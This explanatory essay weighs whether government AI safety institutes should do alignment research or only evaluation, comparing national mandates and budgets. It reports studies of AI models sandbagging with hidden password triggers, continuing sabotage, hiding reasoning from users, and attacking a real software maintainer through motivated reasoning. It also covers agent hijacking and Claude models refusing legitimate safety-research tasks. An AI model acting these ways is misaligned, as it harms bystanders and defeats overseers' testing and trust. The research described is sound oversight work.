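# Should government AI safety institutes do alignment research or keep to evaluation?

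## What are government AI safety institutes, and what is in dispute?

A government AI safety institute is a state body that studies the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Japan, Canada and Singapore followed in 2024, and *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, also lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China. About a dozen governments now have a body of this kind, though the exact count depends on what qualifies, since some gave the job to an existing laboratory or department.

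All of these bodies test AI models or develop ways of testing them. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 commentary on the OECD's AI policy website, lists two other jobs, foundational research and passing information between governments, companies and academics. Few people object to research into better tests, but research into making AI systems behave as intended is more disputed, and governments have made different choices about it.

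### Testers and regulators

Most institutes, unlike regulators, cannot order a company to act or punish it for refusing. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published when the British government founded its institute, states that the new body "is not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions, and would not aim to declare any system safe through its tests. The institute's staff can test a model before release because its developer, the company that trained it, agrees to give them access.

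The US center's agreements with developers are also voluntary, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In May 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were not yet public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the center versions with weakened or removed protections, so that testers can see what the models can do without them. An executive order of June 2026 kept to the voluntary approach. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. A weakness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026),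 is that a major developer can decline.

An episode from the same month shows that a favourable test result does not prevent later restrictions. Agencies inside the US Department of Commerce, which also houses the US center, had tested Fable, a model from the developer Anthropic, and approved it for launch, according to people close to the matter cited in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026). Days after the release, the same department put export controls on Fable and a related model, Mythos, barring foreign nationals from using them. Researchers at Amazon had reported a possible way around Fable's protections. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate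 with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The power to stop the models came from export law, and the testers did not have it.

The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, a part of the European Commission that has its own safety unit and also enforces the EU's AI Act. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and in serious cases request that the developer withdraw or recall a model. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, officials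 say they prefer to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use the formal powers only if those fail. It is less clear whether the Office has enough staff to use those powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its work.

### Training, testing and alignment

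A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models through a process called deep learning instead of writing the rules they follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. The developer sets up a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, then runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the connections to make the next attempt a little better. After a very large number of adjustments, the strengths of the connections, known as weights, hold what the model has learned. Further training turns the raw model into something like an assistant. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

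Models built this way are harder to understand than ordinary programs, whose code an engineer can read to see why they do what they do. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers, and even its developer understands only poorly how they produce a given answer. So people mostly have to try a new model to find out what it will do.

An evaluation measures what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its protections hold. A pre-release test is a set of evaluations that an outside body runs before the public gets the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the institute's methods. The cheapest is a bank of questions, on subjects such as biology or computer security, with answers marked by another AI model using a scheme written by experts. The next is to give the model software tools and a practical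 task with many steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden inside a target computer system. Specialists may also try to get dangerous help from the model, which is called red teaming. The slowest method is a study that compares how well human volunteers do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

The institute sketched a system in which quick tests come first and a worrying result triggers deeper ones. The quick tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. The deepest tests can take several weeks. The process does not end in a certificate, because the institute thought the science was too young to give confident assurances that a system is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or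 risky a model will be in the real world.

An AI system is aligned if it reliably acts as intended, which is a separate question from what it is able to do. Alignment research studies how to make systems act this way and how to tell whether they do. A familiar failure is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan, plainly hoping for approval, and the chatbot praises the plan although the sums don't add up. The chatbot was able to spot the mistake, but it didn't give the honest advice that the developer wanted and the user needed. One likely cause is training that rewards answers people rate highly, since people tend to like agreement. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a study showing that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model's answer is. Bad advice about a business plan is a small harm, but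 misalignment is more worrying when a model runs software, handles money or writes code with little supervision, because its actions can then depart a long way from what people intended before anyone notices.

Safeguards are technical measures that prevent people from misusing a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a chemical weapon. The weakness that Amazon's researchers reported in Fable was in its safeguards, because a user could get around them to extract information about software flaws. Nobody was attacking the flattering chatbot, so a stronger filter against misuse would not have helped the person with the business plan.

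### The two positions

People who want institutes to keep to measurement point to what a public body does well. An outside tester with no product to sell has credibility that a developer testing its own model lacks. Governments also hold secret information about weapons and hostile groups that developers cannot see, and some of the most serious tests depend directly on it. In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball called measuring and understanding catastrophic AI risks "obviously a government function" and took comfort in the fact that the US institute did this without regulatory powers. Ball wanted a larger institute with a wider role in evaluation, including building tools and guidelines that would help a hospital, for example, find out whether an AI system was reliable enough to update patient records. The essay does not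 argue against alignment research in government, but it does show that an institute confined to measurement could still be large.

The same camp doubts that a state can supply what much alignment research needs: deep access to a model's workings, a great deal of computing power, and researchers who stay with a problem for years. Commentary on the OECD's site was already noting in 2024 that companies had promised institutes access to their models, but perhaps not the kind that thorough work needs, and that institutes had to compete for staff with very well-funded firms. Continuity is another worry. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* recounts that the US center has changed its name and mission, and that one director lost the post after four days. The center's core testing work stayed largely the same throughout, which supporters of a narrow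 remit can cite in their favour, since testing seems to survive political change fairly well.

The opposing view is that institutes should work on remedies as well as measure dangers. The British government took roughly this view from the start. In its founding paper for the institute, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that "system evaluations alone are not sufficient", and that people's ability to build powerful systems was outpacing their ability to make them safe. If so, an institute that only tests will produce ever more precise warnings about problems that nobody knows how to fix. Developers work on fixes, but they compete with one another, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of development can lead them to prioritize speed over managing risk.

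A second argument on this side is that an institute that gave up alignment science would gradually lose its ability to evaluate models. A test is informative only if the model behaves roughly the same way during the test as it will afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A low score might mean that the model cannot do the task, or that it can but did not show it. Telling these apart requires some understanding of why models act as they do, which is a central subject of alignment research.

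Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much alignment science a good tester needs, whether a tester can get it from outside, and whether governments can provide the models, computers and stable jobs that the research requires. It also matters who else would do the research. The UK founding paper limited the institute to research that universities and companies cannot or do not take forward. Both camps could accept that rule and still disagree about which research meets it.

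### Options between the extremes

A government can choose from at least five arrangements, not just testing alone or a large research programme. The arrangements differ mainly in who carries out the alignment research and who pays for it.

| Option | What the institute's own staff do | Who does the alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation only | Test models and develop tests | Developers, universities and charities, without the institute's money |
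| Evaluation with a small expert staff | Test models; a few specialists follow and judge alignment work | The same outsiders |
| Grants to outsiders | Test models; choose, fund and oversee projects | Outside researchers, with the institute's money |
| Full in-house programme | Test models and run their own alignment experiments | The institute |
| Separate public research body | Test models | Another state-funded organisation |

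Doing only evaluation is the cheapest option and the easiest to explain to a finance ministry, but it may leave the institute unable to judge a developer's account of its own alignment work. Adding a few specialists is meant to fix this by making the institute a smart buyer, an organisation with enough in-house expertise to specify, choose and judge the technical work it relies on. How many specialists this would take is an open question.

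Grants let a government draw on people who would never join the civil service, and they are easier to start or stop than a laboratory. But the institute still needs at least some of the specialists in the row above to judge which proposals are worth funding. In a full programme of in-house research, the institute's own staff do the research, so the people who study misaligned behaviour work alongside the people who test for it. This option also requires the most access and computing power, and the highest pay.

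If a separate public body does the alignment research, the institute never has to assess a method it designed itself. The drawback is that the second organisation must get its own access to models and recruit from the same small pool of researchers. France offers a partial precedent. According to Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, it gave its AI evaluation work to a national computer science institute, Inria, and a national measurement laboratory, LNE, both of which long predate frontier models.

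These arrangements can overlap. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has a budget of £66 million a year, lists pre-release testing, in-house research and more than £15 million in grants among its activities. An institute can also switch between arrangements as its staff and funding change, although a later government would need longer to rebuild a research team than a grant scheme.

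## Where does evaluation end and alignment research begin?

A rule that an institute should keep to evaluation is useful only if people can tell where evaluation stops, and a lot of published work is close to that boundary. This work falls into roughly five kinds, ranging from plain measurement to repair. The examples come from *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of posts by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

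1. Testing a capability, meaning whether a model can do something at all. In spring 2026 the institute put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through simulated cyber-attacks, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the multi-step simulations from beginning to end.
2. Testing how a model tends to behave. In June 2026 the institute released a benchmark, in five languages and in both text and speech, for whether AI systems disclose what they are when someone asks.
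3. Detecting behaviour that a model conceals. In December 2025 the institute published a trial of ten ways to catch a model that does badly on a test on purpose.
4. Explaining the cause of a behaviour. In April 2026 the institute described methods for working out when and why models act against a user's intentions, looking at the effect of the model's surroundings.
5. Changing training to remove a behaviour. A researcher might alter what training rewards, so that a chatbot stops flattering people. The closest entry on the list is an October 2026 study of biological models, in which the institute assessed leaving some material out of the training data. That worked, though further training might undo it, and it takes away knowledge, not a bad habit.

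Practically everyone would call the cyber test evaluation and a cure for flattery alignment research. The arguments start over the work in between.

### Three ways to draw the line

Evaluation measures a risk and alignment research reduces it, but the same work can serve both purposes. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes testing various models with a large set of criminal requests to see which ones comply. The institute also passes the results to developers so that they can improve the training that teaches models to refuse. The Alignment Project, the institute's grant scheme for alignment research, includes UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* among its research areas, on the reasoning that researchers need measurable tasks before they can tell whether a proposed solution works. A minister could therefore approve funding for that area under a policy of paying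 only for evaluation or only for alignment research.

Whether the researcher alters the model does not reliably separate evaluation from alignment research, though it looks like a firmer rule because an outsider could check it. The research agenda puts "capabilities post-training" under measurement. Staff train a model further to get its best performance, since a test of the unimproved model could understate what a determined user would get out of it. The institute's October 2026 study of why a model misbehaved, which UK AISI files under "Alignment", changed no model's weights. The researchers only edited the notes that the models were working from.

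Output doesn't separate the two either. Evaluation is meant to produce a verdict on a model and alignment research a method, but evaluators produce methods all the time. UK AISI, for example, has a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, which saves computing power and has nothing to do with alignment. Some projects produce both a verdict and a method. When the institute tested three Claude models for misalignment in November 2025, it produced a finding about those models and new software for making tests more realistic. It needed the software to get the finding, so a rule that allowed verdicts but banned methods would have stopped the project.

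### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Developers and governments use capability tests to decide how much protection a model needs, so a model that hides a dangerous ability may be released with too little. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways sandbagging could arise. A model might underperform strategically, training meant to remove a dangerous ability might only hide it, or someone might train a model to fool the testers.

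To find out whether testers would notice, the researchers, most of them at UK AISI, split into two teams. The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly unless the input contained a hidden password, so that the team could prove the ability was still there. One of these sandbaggers, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model across many tasks. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking exercises, and its password was indentation of two spaces instead of the usual four. The other three models were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as piling up double negatives or switching languages mid-thought, to make them look suspicious.

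The blue team received the models, their test scores and a small model it knew to be honest, and had to identify which models were sandbagging. The researchers tested ten methods from three families, including some they tried only after the game.

| Family | Methods | How they did |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, using only what goes in and comes out | Reading transcripts; prompts meant to raise performance or draw a confession; having the model write the user's side of a conversation | Mostly misleading |
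| White-box, using the model's internal workings | Two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers that read internal activity; adding noise to the weights; splitting internal activity into features people can interpret | Some promise, but easily confused |
| Training-based | Training on one solved example from the same test; training on an example from a different test; training the model not to refuse | One example from the same test restored full performance; the other two were unreliable |

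In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It judged one of the five models correctly. It wrongly accused all three honest models and wrongly cleared Cedar, writing that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes had flagged Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

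In a second round, the team had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It took a problem that a suspect model had struggled with, found a stronger model's correct solution, and trained the suspect repeatedly on that single example. Cedar's scores rose sharply, so the team caught it, and the team also cleared an honest model it had wrongly accused. But it ran out of time to try the technique on hacking exercises and talked itself out of its correct suspicion of Oak. It finished with two out of five, which is worse than guessing. Later analysis showed that the technique would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

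This is an imperfect detector because honest models sometimes improve as well. One of them gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. That isn't a problem for a tester who only wants a true capability score, since the score is useful whether the model was hiding its ability or just needed help to show it. UK AISI's project summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, argues that detection is still worth having because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It also acknowledges that outside testers cannot always train the models they test.

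The game is a difficult case for all three rules. Taylor and colleagues set out to study detection, and they altered every model involved. Their most practical result was a method for removing the behaviour, and they recommend that developers use this method.

The results may not carry over to real sandbagging. The red team trained its models to underperform by reflex, while a real sandbagger would probably have to reason about when to underperform and by how much, which might give it away. But the training that worked on Cedar might not work on a model with its own reasons to hide an ability. The sample of one blue team and ten models, counting those from a practice game, is also too small to give a reliable error rate.

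It is also unclear how often sandbagging happens outside such exercises. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, an update on an earlier stage of the research, says that staff searched the institute's past test runs and found no evidence of sandbagging, though in some runs models had noticed that they were being tested. In November 2026, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* said that current models still did not appear to sabotage research on their own, but noted that OpenAI had reported signs of covert underperformance in some models.

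### Would a model sabotage safety research?

Since 2025, UK AISI has been testing whether AI models sabotage research. AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with research, including research on making later models safe, and a misaligned model could do that work badly without anyone noticing. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, published in November 2025, reports tests of three of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

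Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. A typical job was to help make another model less inclined to preserve itself, and every job offered ways to do it badly on purpose. A second AI model played the human users and simulated the computer system's responses. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which also covers OpenAI's GPT-5. They varied the goal of the research, the method, whether the model was working on its own replacement, and whether it worked alone or with a user. An automatic grader flagged a few cases of sabotage. People read a sample of these and found that every case in the sample was a false alarm.

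The researchers did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, objecting for instance that a model should not take part in its own training. Sonnet 4.5 even refused when the researchers asked it to tidy up the text of their test scenarios. Such refusals would be a problem for a company that relied on the model for safety work, although refusing openly is not sabotage.

The clean result on sabotage is weaker evidence of alignment if the models knew they were being tested, as they may have. A driver who keeps to the speed limit with an examiner in the car may or may not do so every day, and the test can't show which. Similarly, a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is well aligned or only because it knows it is being tested.

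Souly and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can recognize a test. The first is through the environment, for example when a tool returns obviously fake results. They dealt with much of this by copying the design of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and running ordinary jobs through the copy. When models were asked to tell these runs from real ones, the best model was right 62 percent of the time, not far above chance. The second is through the task itself. Few models in ordinary use are asked to weaken another model's instinct for self-preservation, so a model has good reason to suspect a test however realistic the setting is. Models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios when asked. Souly and colleagues think this kind of recognition may be partly unavoidable, though it would matter less if models met the same tasks in real use, because they would then suspect a test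 there too.

In April 2026 the institute tested four newer Claude models on a larger set of 297 scenarios and reported the results in UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It again found no spontaneous sabotage, and the two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused. A new test had each model take over partway through a job that an earlier assistant had begun to sabotage, to see whether it would correct the sabotage or continue it. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 never. When Mythos Preview continued from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, what it told the user differed from its private reasoning 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the institute doesn't know why.

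UK AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the tests, and all of them could tell the scenarios from real use when asked. It had also tried only a limited range of situations. Opus 4.7's perfect score is especially hard to interpret because, as Kirk, Souly and colleagues note in the research paper of the same title, the pre-release version of the model was notably more likely to raise the possibility of a test unprompted.

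### From a cyber test to a study of causes

In July 2026 an ordinary capability test at UK AISI revealed an alignment problem. The institute was measuring how well models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the tests ran "under deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters off. AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July, according to extracts from the technical report that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project unrelated to the test and to deceive the project's maintainer.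 The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

An institute that kept strictly to evaluation could have counted the incidents, secured the test environment and stopped there. UK AISI did tighten its security, but the count could not show whether the model had understood that its target was a real person. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people involved "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Clearer information might prevent a repeat if the model had made an honest mistake, but would not help much if it would have gone ahead anyway. The institute could not blame the set-up alone either. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, in Civil Service World, reports the institute's statement that some runs went wrong even though the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

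In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which tried to answer this question by replaying the incident with changes to what the model was told. On long jobs, software periodically condenses a model's work so far into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the harmful step and added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue offline, with another AI system simulating the responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

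With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But its conduct did not change, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This behavior is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

Järviniemi and colleagues think "motivated reasoning" is the more likely explanation. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for treating the maintainer as fictional. A common one was that an AI must be running the project because it contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Every bad argument they observed supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did,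 so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of trouble may therefore find only a calm explanation of why everything is fine.

The team then ran eight models through 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The rates for Anthropic's later models were much lower, at 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. The rate for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 was also zero.

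Test recognition again makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic had fixed the problem. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition. Test recognition may instead have made GPT-6 Astra look worse than it is. In 89 percent of runs, its reasoning stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and a model may behave worse when it concludes that nobody can be hurt. The researchers nevertheless advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated, because Mythos 5 reasoned that way about real people. This advice on how to run evaluations came from an alignment study.

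They are less sure of the cause, but they suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning arrives at whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. The evidence is indirect because it comes largely from the models' own written reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify. The team also lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5.

### How much of the dispute is about labels?

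Judging by these projects, much of the distinction between evaluation and alignment research is a matter of labelling. UK AISI files the April sabotage tests under "Red Team" and the October study under "Alignment", yet four of the six people who wrote the October study had also worked on the April tests. A fifth, Jordan Taylor, had helped lead the sandbagging game. A government that disliked the word "alignment" could fund the same people to do the same work and call it advanced evaluation or incident investigation. Detecting and explaining concealed behaviour costs more than running a bank of test questions and requires deeper access to models, but those are reasons to debate budgets and access, whatever the work is called.

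Research into new training methods is different, and relabelling it doesn't settle the disagreement. Testing the October hypothesis properly would mean training models under different reward schemes, comparing how they reason, and looking for a scheme under which they do the work without the self-serving arguments. Training Cedar on one solved problem also changed a model, but only to measure it accurately, whereas a new training method is meant for the models that developers release to the public. An institute that designed one, as UK AISI has begun trying to do, might later have to test models that a developer had built with it. Järviniemi and colleagues did not go this far and recommended that others take up the question, including researchers with detailed knowledge of the training process. Someone who wants institutes to keep to evaluation could accept everything UK AISI did after the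 July incident and still want it to stop there.

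## What research have governments asked their institutes to do?

Few governments have asked their institutes to design new training methods. The UK's institute is the only one that clearly does alignment research with its own staff. Canada pays outside researchers to do it, and the United States has given similar work to other agencies. Most other governments want their institutes to test models and write guidance for testers.

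The table shows the position in late 2026, but several of the budgets and job descriptions date from 2024, when the Centre for Future Generations compared the first institutes. A kind of work counts here if the mandate covers it or the institute has published an example.

| Institute | Year | Parent body | Power over developers | Official budget | Kinds of work | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
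| UK | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | £66 million a year | All five | In-house and by grant |
| United States | 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Capability tests, behaviour tests, detection of concealed behaviour in foreign models | Not at all; other agencies fund it |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Can demand access and impose fines | €46.5 million to set up | Capability and behaviour tests | None named |
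| Japan | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | – | Capability and behaviour tests | None named |
| Singapore | 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | None | S$50 million in 2022, for the centre it grew from | Capability and behaviour tests, with room for training methods | Permitted in-house |
| Canada | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | C$50 million over five years | Capability and behaviour tests; grants reach further | By grant |
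| South Korea | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None | – | Capability and behaviour tests | Permitted in-house |
| France | 2025 | Several existing state bodies, including Inria and LNE | None | – | Capability and behaviour tests | None named |
| Australia | 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None | A$29.9 million | Capability tests, assessment of loss-of-control risks | None named |
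| India | 2025 | IndiaAI Mission | None | – | Tests and tools, through universities | Grants for related work |

### The United States

The US mandate once left plenty of room for alignment research. In May 2024 the Commerce Department based its plans for the new institute on the principle that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety", according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The institute's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the people and organisations working in the field. Paul Christiano, its first head of AI safety, had led alignment research at OpenAI. Even then, most of the work the institute planned was not alignment research. The Centre for Future Generations listed "fundamental AI safety research" among the institute's activities in 2024, but the examples were deepfake detection,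 model security, best practices and standards.

The center's present mandate is narrower. It now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and "collaborative research". The center develops guidelines, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and defends American companies against foreign rules that the US government considers burdensome. NIST does not list alignment research among the center's tasks, although on a generous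 reading some of it could count as collaborative research.

One of the center's tasks, looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, comes close to alignment research. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. The same methods would work on an American model, but the mandate mentions this kind of search only for foreign ones. The center's instructions also use the word "alignment", but with another meaning. NIST (2026) quotes the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for evaluations of Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

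Most of what the center has published fits this mandate. One line of work concerns agent hijacking, in which an AI agent that reads someone's email, for example, may follow an instruction that an attacker has planted there. To measure the risk, the center built a replica of Google's office software and used AI models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It published its first experiments in January 2025. It has since built a system that tries many variations of an attack, improves the promising ones, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST concluded that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model will resist an attacker who adapts, and found that the Chinese models in its comparison were much easier to hijack than the American ones.

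The center has also published research on how AI agents cheat on evaluations. Cheating is an alignment problem because the agent gets a high score without doing what the tester wanted. The center has no alignment task, but it studied cheating because it was spoiling the center's measurements.

The center's work since the summer of 2026 is harder to describe. It has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had stopped. Guidance is still coming out, including a NIST draft on measuring uplift (how much a model adds to what people could do without it), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Outsiders can therefore see how the center thinks others should test models, but not much of what it finds in its own tests.

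The center's budget would rule out a large research programme even if its mandate allowed one. The center gets about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to ABC News. The administration asked Congress to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027, according to budget slides from NIST (2026). In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the center in law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, the only one of these figures that would have put the center's funding ahead of the UK institute's. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

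### American alignment research outside the center

The US government does fund work very similar to alignment research, but through other agencies. The Action Plan called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. It put DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in charge, with the center and the National Science Foundation as partners. The agencies launched it in June 2026.

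DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which is close to the usual definition of alignment. One research challenge under this heading concerns two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the developer rewards the wrong thing, as when a chatbot earns high ratings for flattery. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns something that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. DARPA wants models that detect when a situation is beyond their abilities and ask a person for guidance, and it suggests new forms of training as one way to build them. New training methods are the fifth kind of work, which the center's own mandate leaves out.

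University teams will lead the projects and get access to large-scale computing power and frontier models, while a nonprofit runs the forum that selects and manages the work. The center helps set the agenda. DARPA drew the research challenges partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. It justifies public funding by arguing that companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. That argument is plausible for the handling of classified data but less convincing for reliable instruction-following, since every developer would like to sell models that do this.

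The programme received nearly 130 responses to its call for ideas, according to its own page, DARPA's *AI Forge*, but it is too early to judge the research. The arrangement is closest to the separate public research body described earlier, and it makes the US position look less like a rejection of alignment research than the center's mandate suggests.

### Canada, Asia, Europe and Australia

Canada split its institute's research between two organisations when it launched the institute in November 2024. The National Research Council, a federal research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses, and CIFAR, a research charity based in Toronto, funds projects that academics propose. CIFAR's programme has funded alignment work, and the Canadian institute is also a partner in the UK's Alignment Project. Canada can therefore take part in alignment research without a large laboratory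 of its own, which would be hard to run on C$10 million a year.

Singapore's institute has one of the broadest mandates. The government built it on the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre dating from 2022. The Centre for Future Generations lists "Safe Model Design, Development and Deployment" among the institute's areas of work, alongside testing and ways of showing where AI-generated content came from. Designing a safe model could include training it to act as intended, so alignment research would fall well within the mandate. However, the institute's latest essay for the international network discusses how to evaluate a whole AI system, including its tools and users, and not just the model.

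Japan's institute works on possible standards and on how to design and carry out evaluations. Its guidance on incidents is based on the premise that some failures cannot be prevented. The institute therefore proposes that evaluators check whether an operator can see what an AI system is doing and contain it if it goes wrong. Both abilities are useful against a misaligned model, but they don't make it better aligned.

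South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public research laboratory. Unlike the US center, it has a statutory basis, the country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act covers research on safety technology as well as on evaluation methods, which allows alignment work.

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security has the mandate its name describes. It coordinates existing bodies, including Inria, so the French government could ask Inria's computer scientists to do alignment research without changing the institute's job.

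The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers, and its mandate is mainly to use them. It draws up codes of practice, enforces the AI Act and evaluates models that could pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Centre for Future Generations argued in 2024 that the Office was a poor fit for an institute's scientific work, because it had been designed around the Act and still had no head for its safety unit more than three months after its launch. It suggested leaving the scientific work to a new body, possibly a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory. The argument for separating research from enforcement would hold even if the Office had hired faster.

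Australia announced its institute in November 2025. The institute's job advertisements, which the blog hey.paris quotes, mention chemical and biological misuse, cyber capabilities and "loss-of-control scenarios". Loss of control is an alignment concern, since a well-aligned system would not try to escape control. But the government described the institute's role as monitoring, testing and sharing information, and nothing in the announcement commits it to working on ways to prevent loss of control.

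India announced an institute in January 2025 that works through universities and other partners instead of a central laboratory. The wider IndiaAI Mission has funded projects on subjects such as bias, explaining a model's decisions and making models forget material. Some of these projects overlap with alignment research. Germany signed the agreement behind the international network in 2024, but neither Germany nor India is on the current list of members, which does include Kenya.

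### Why the mandates differ

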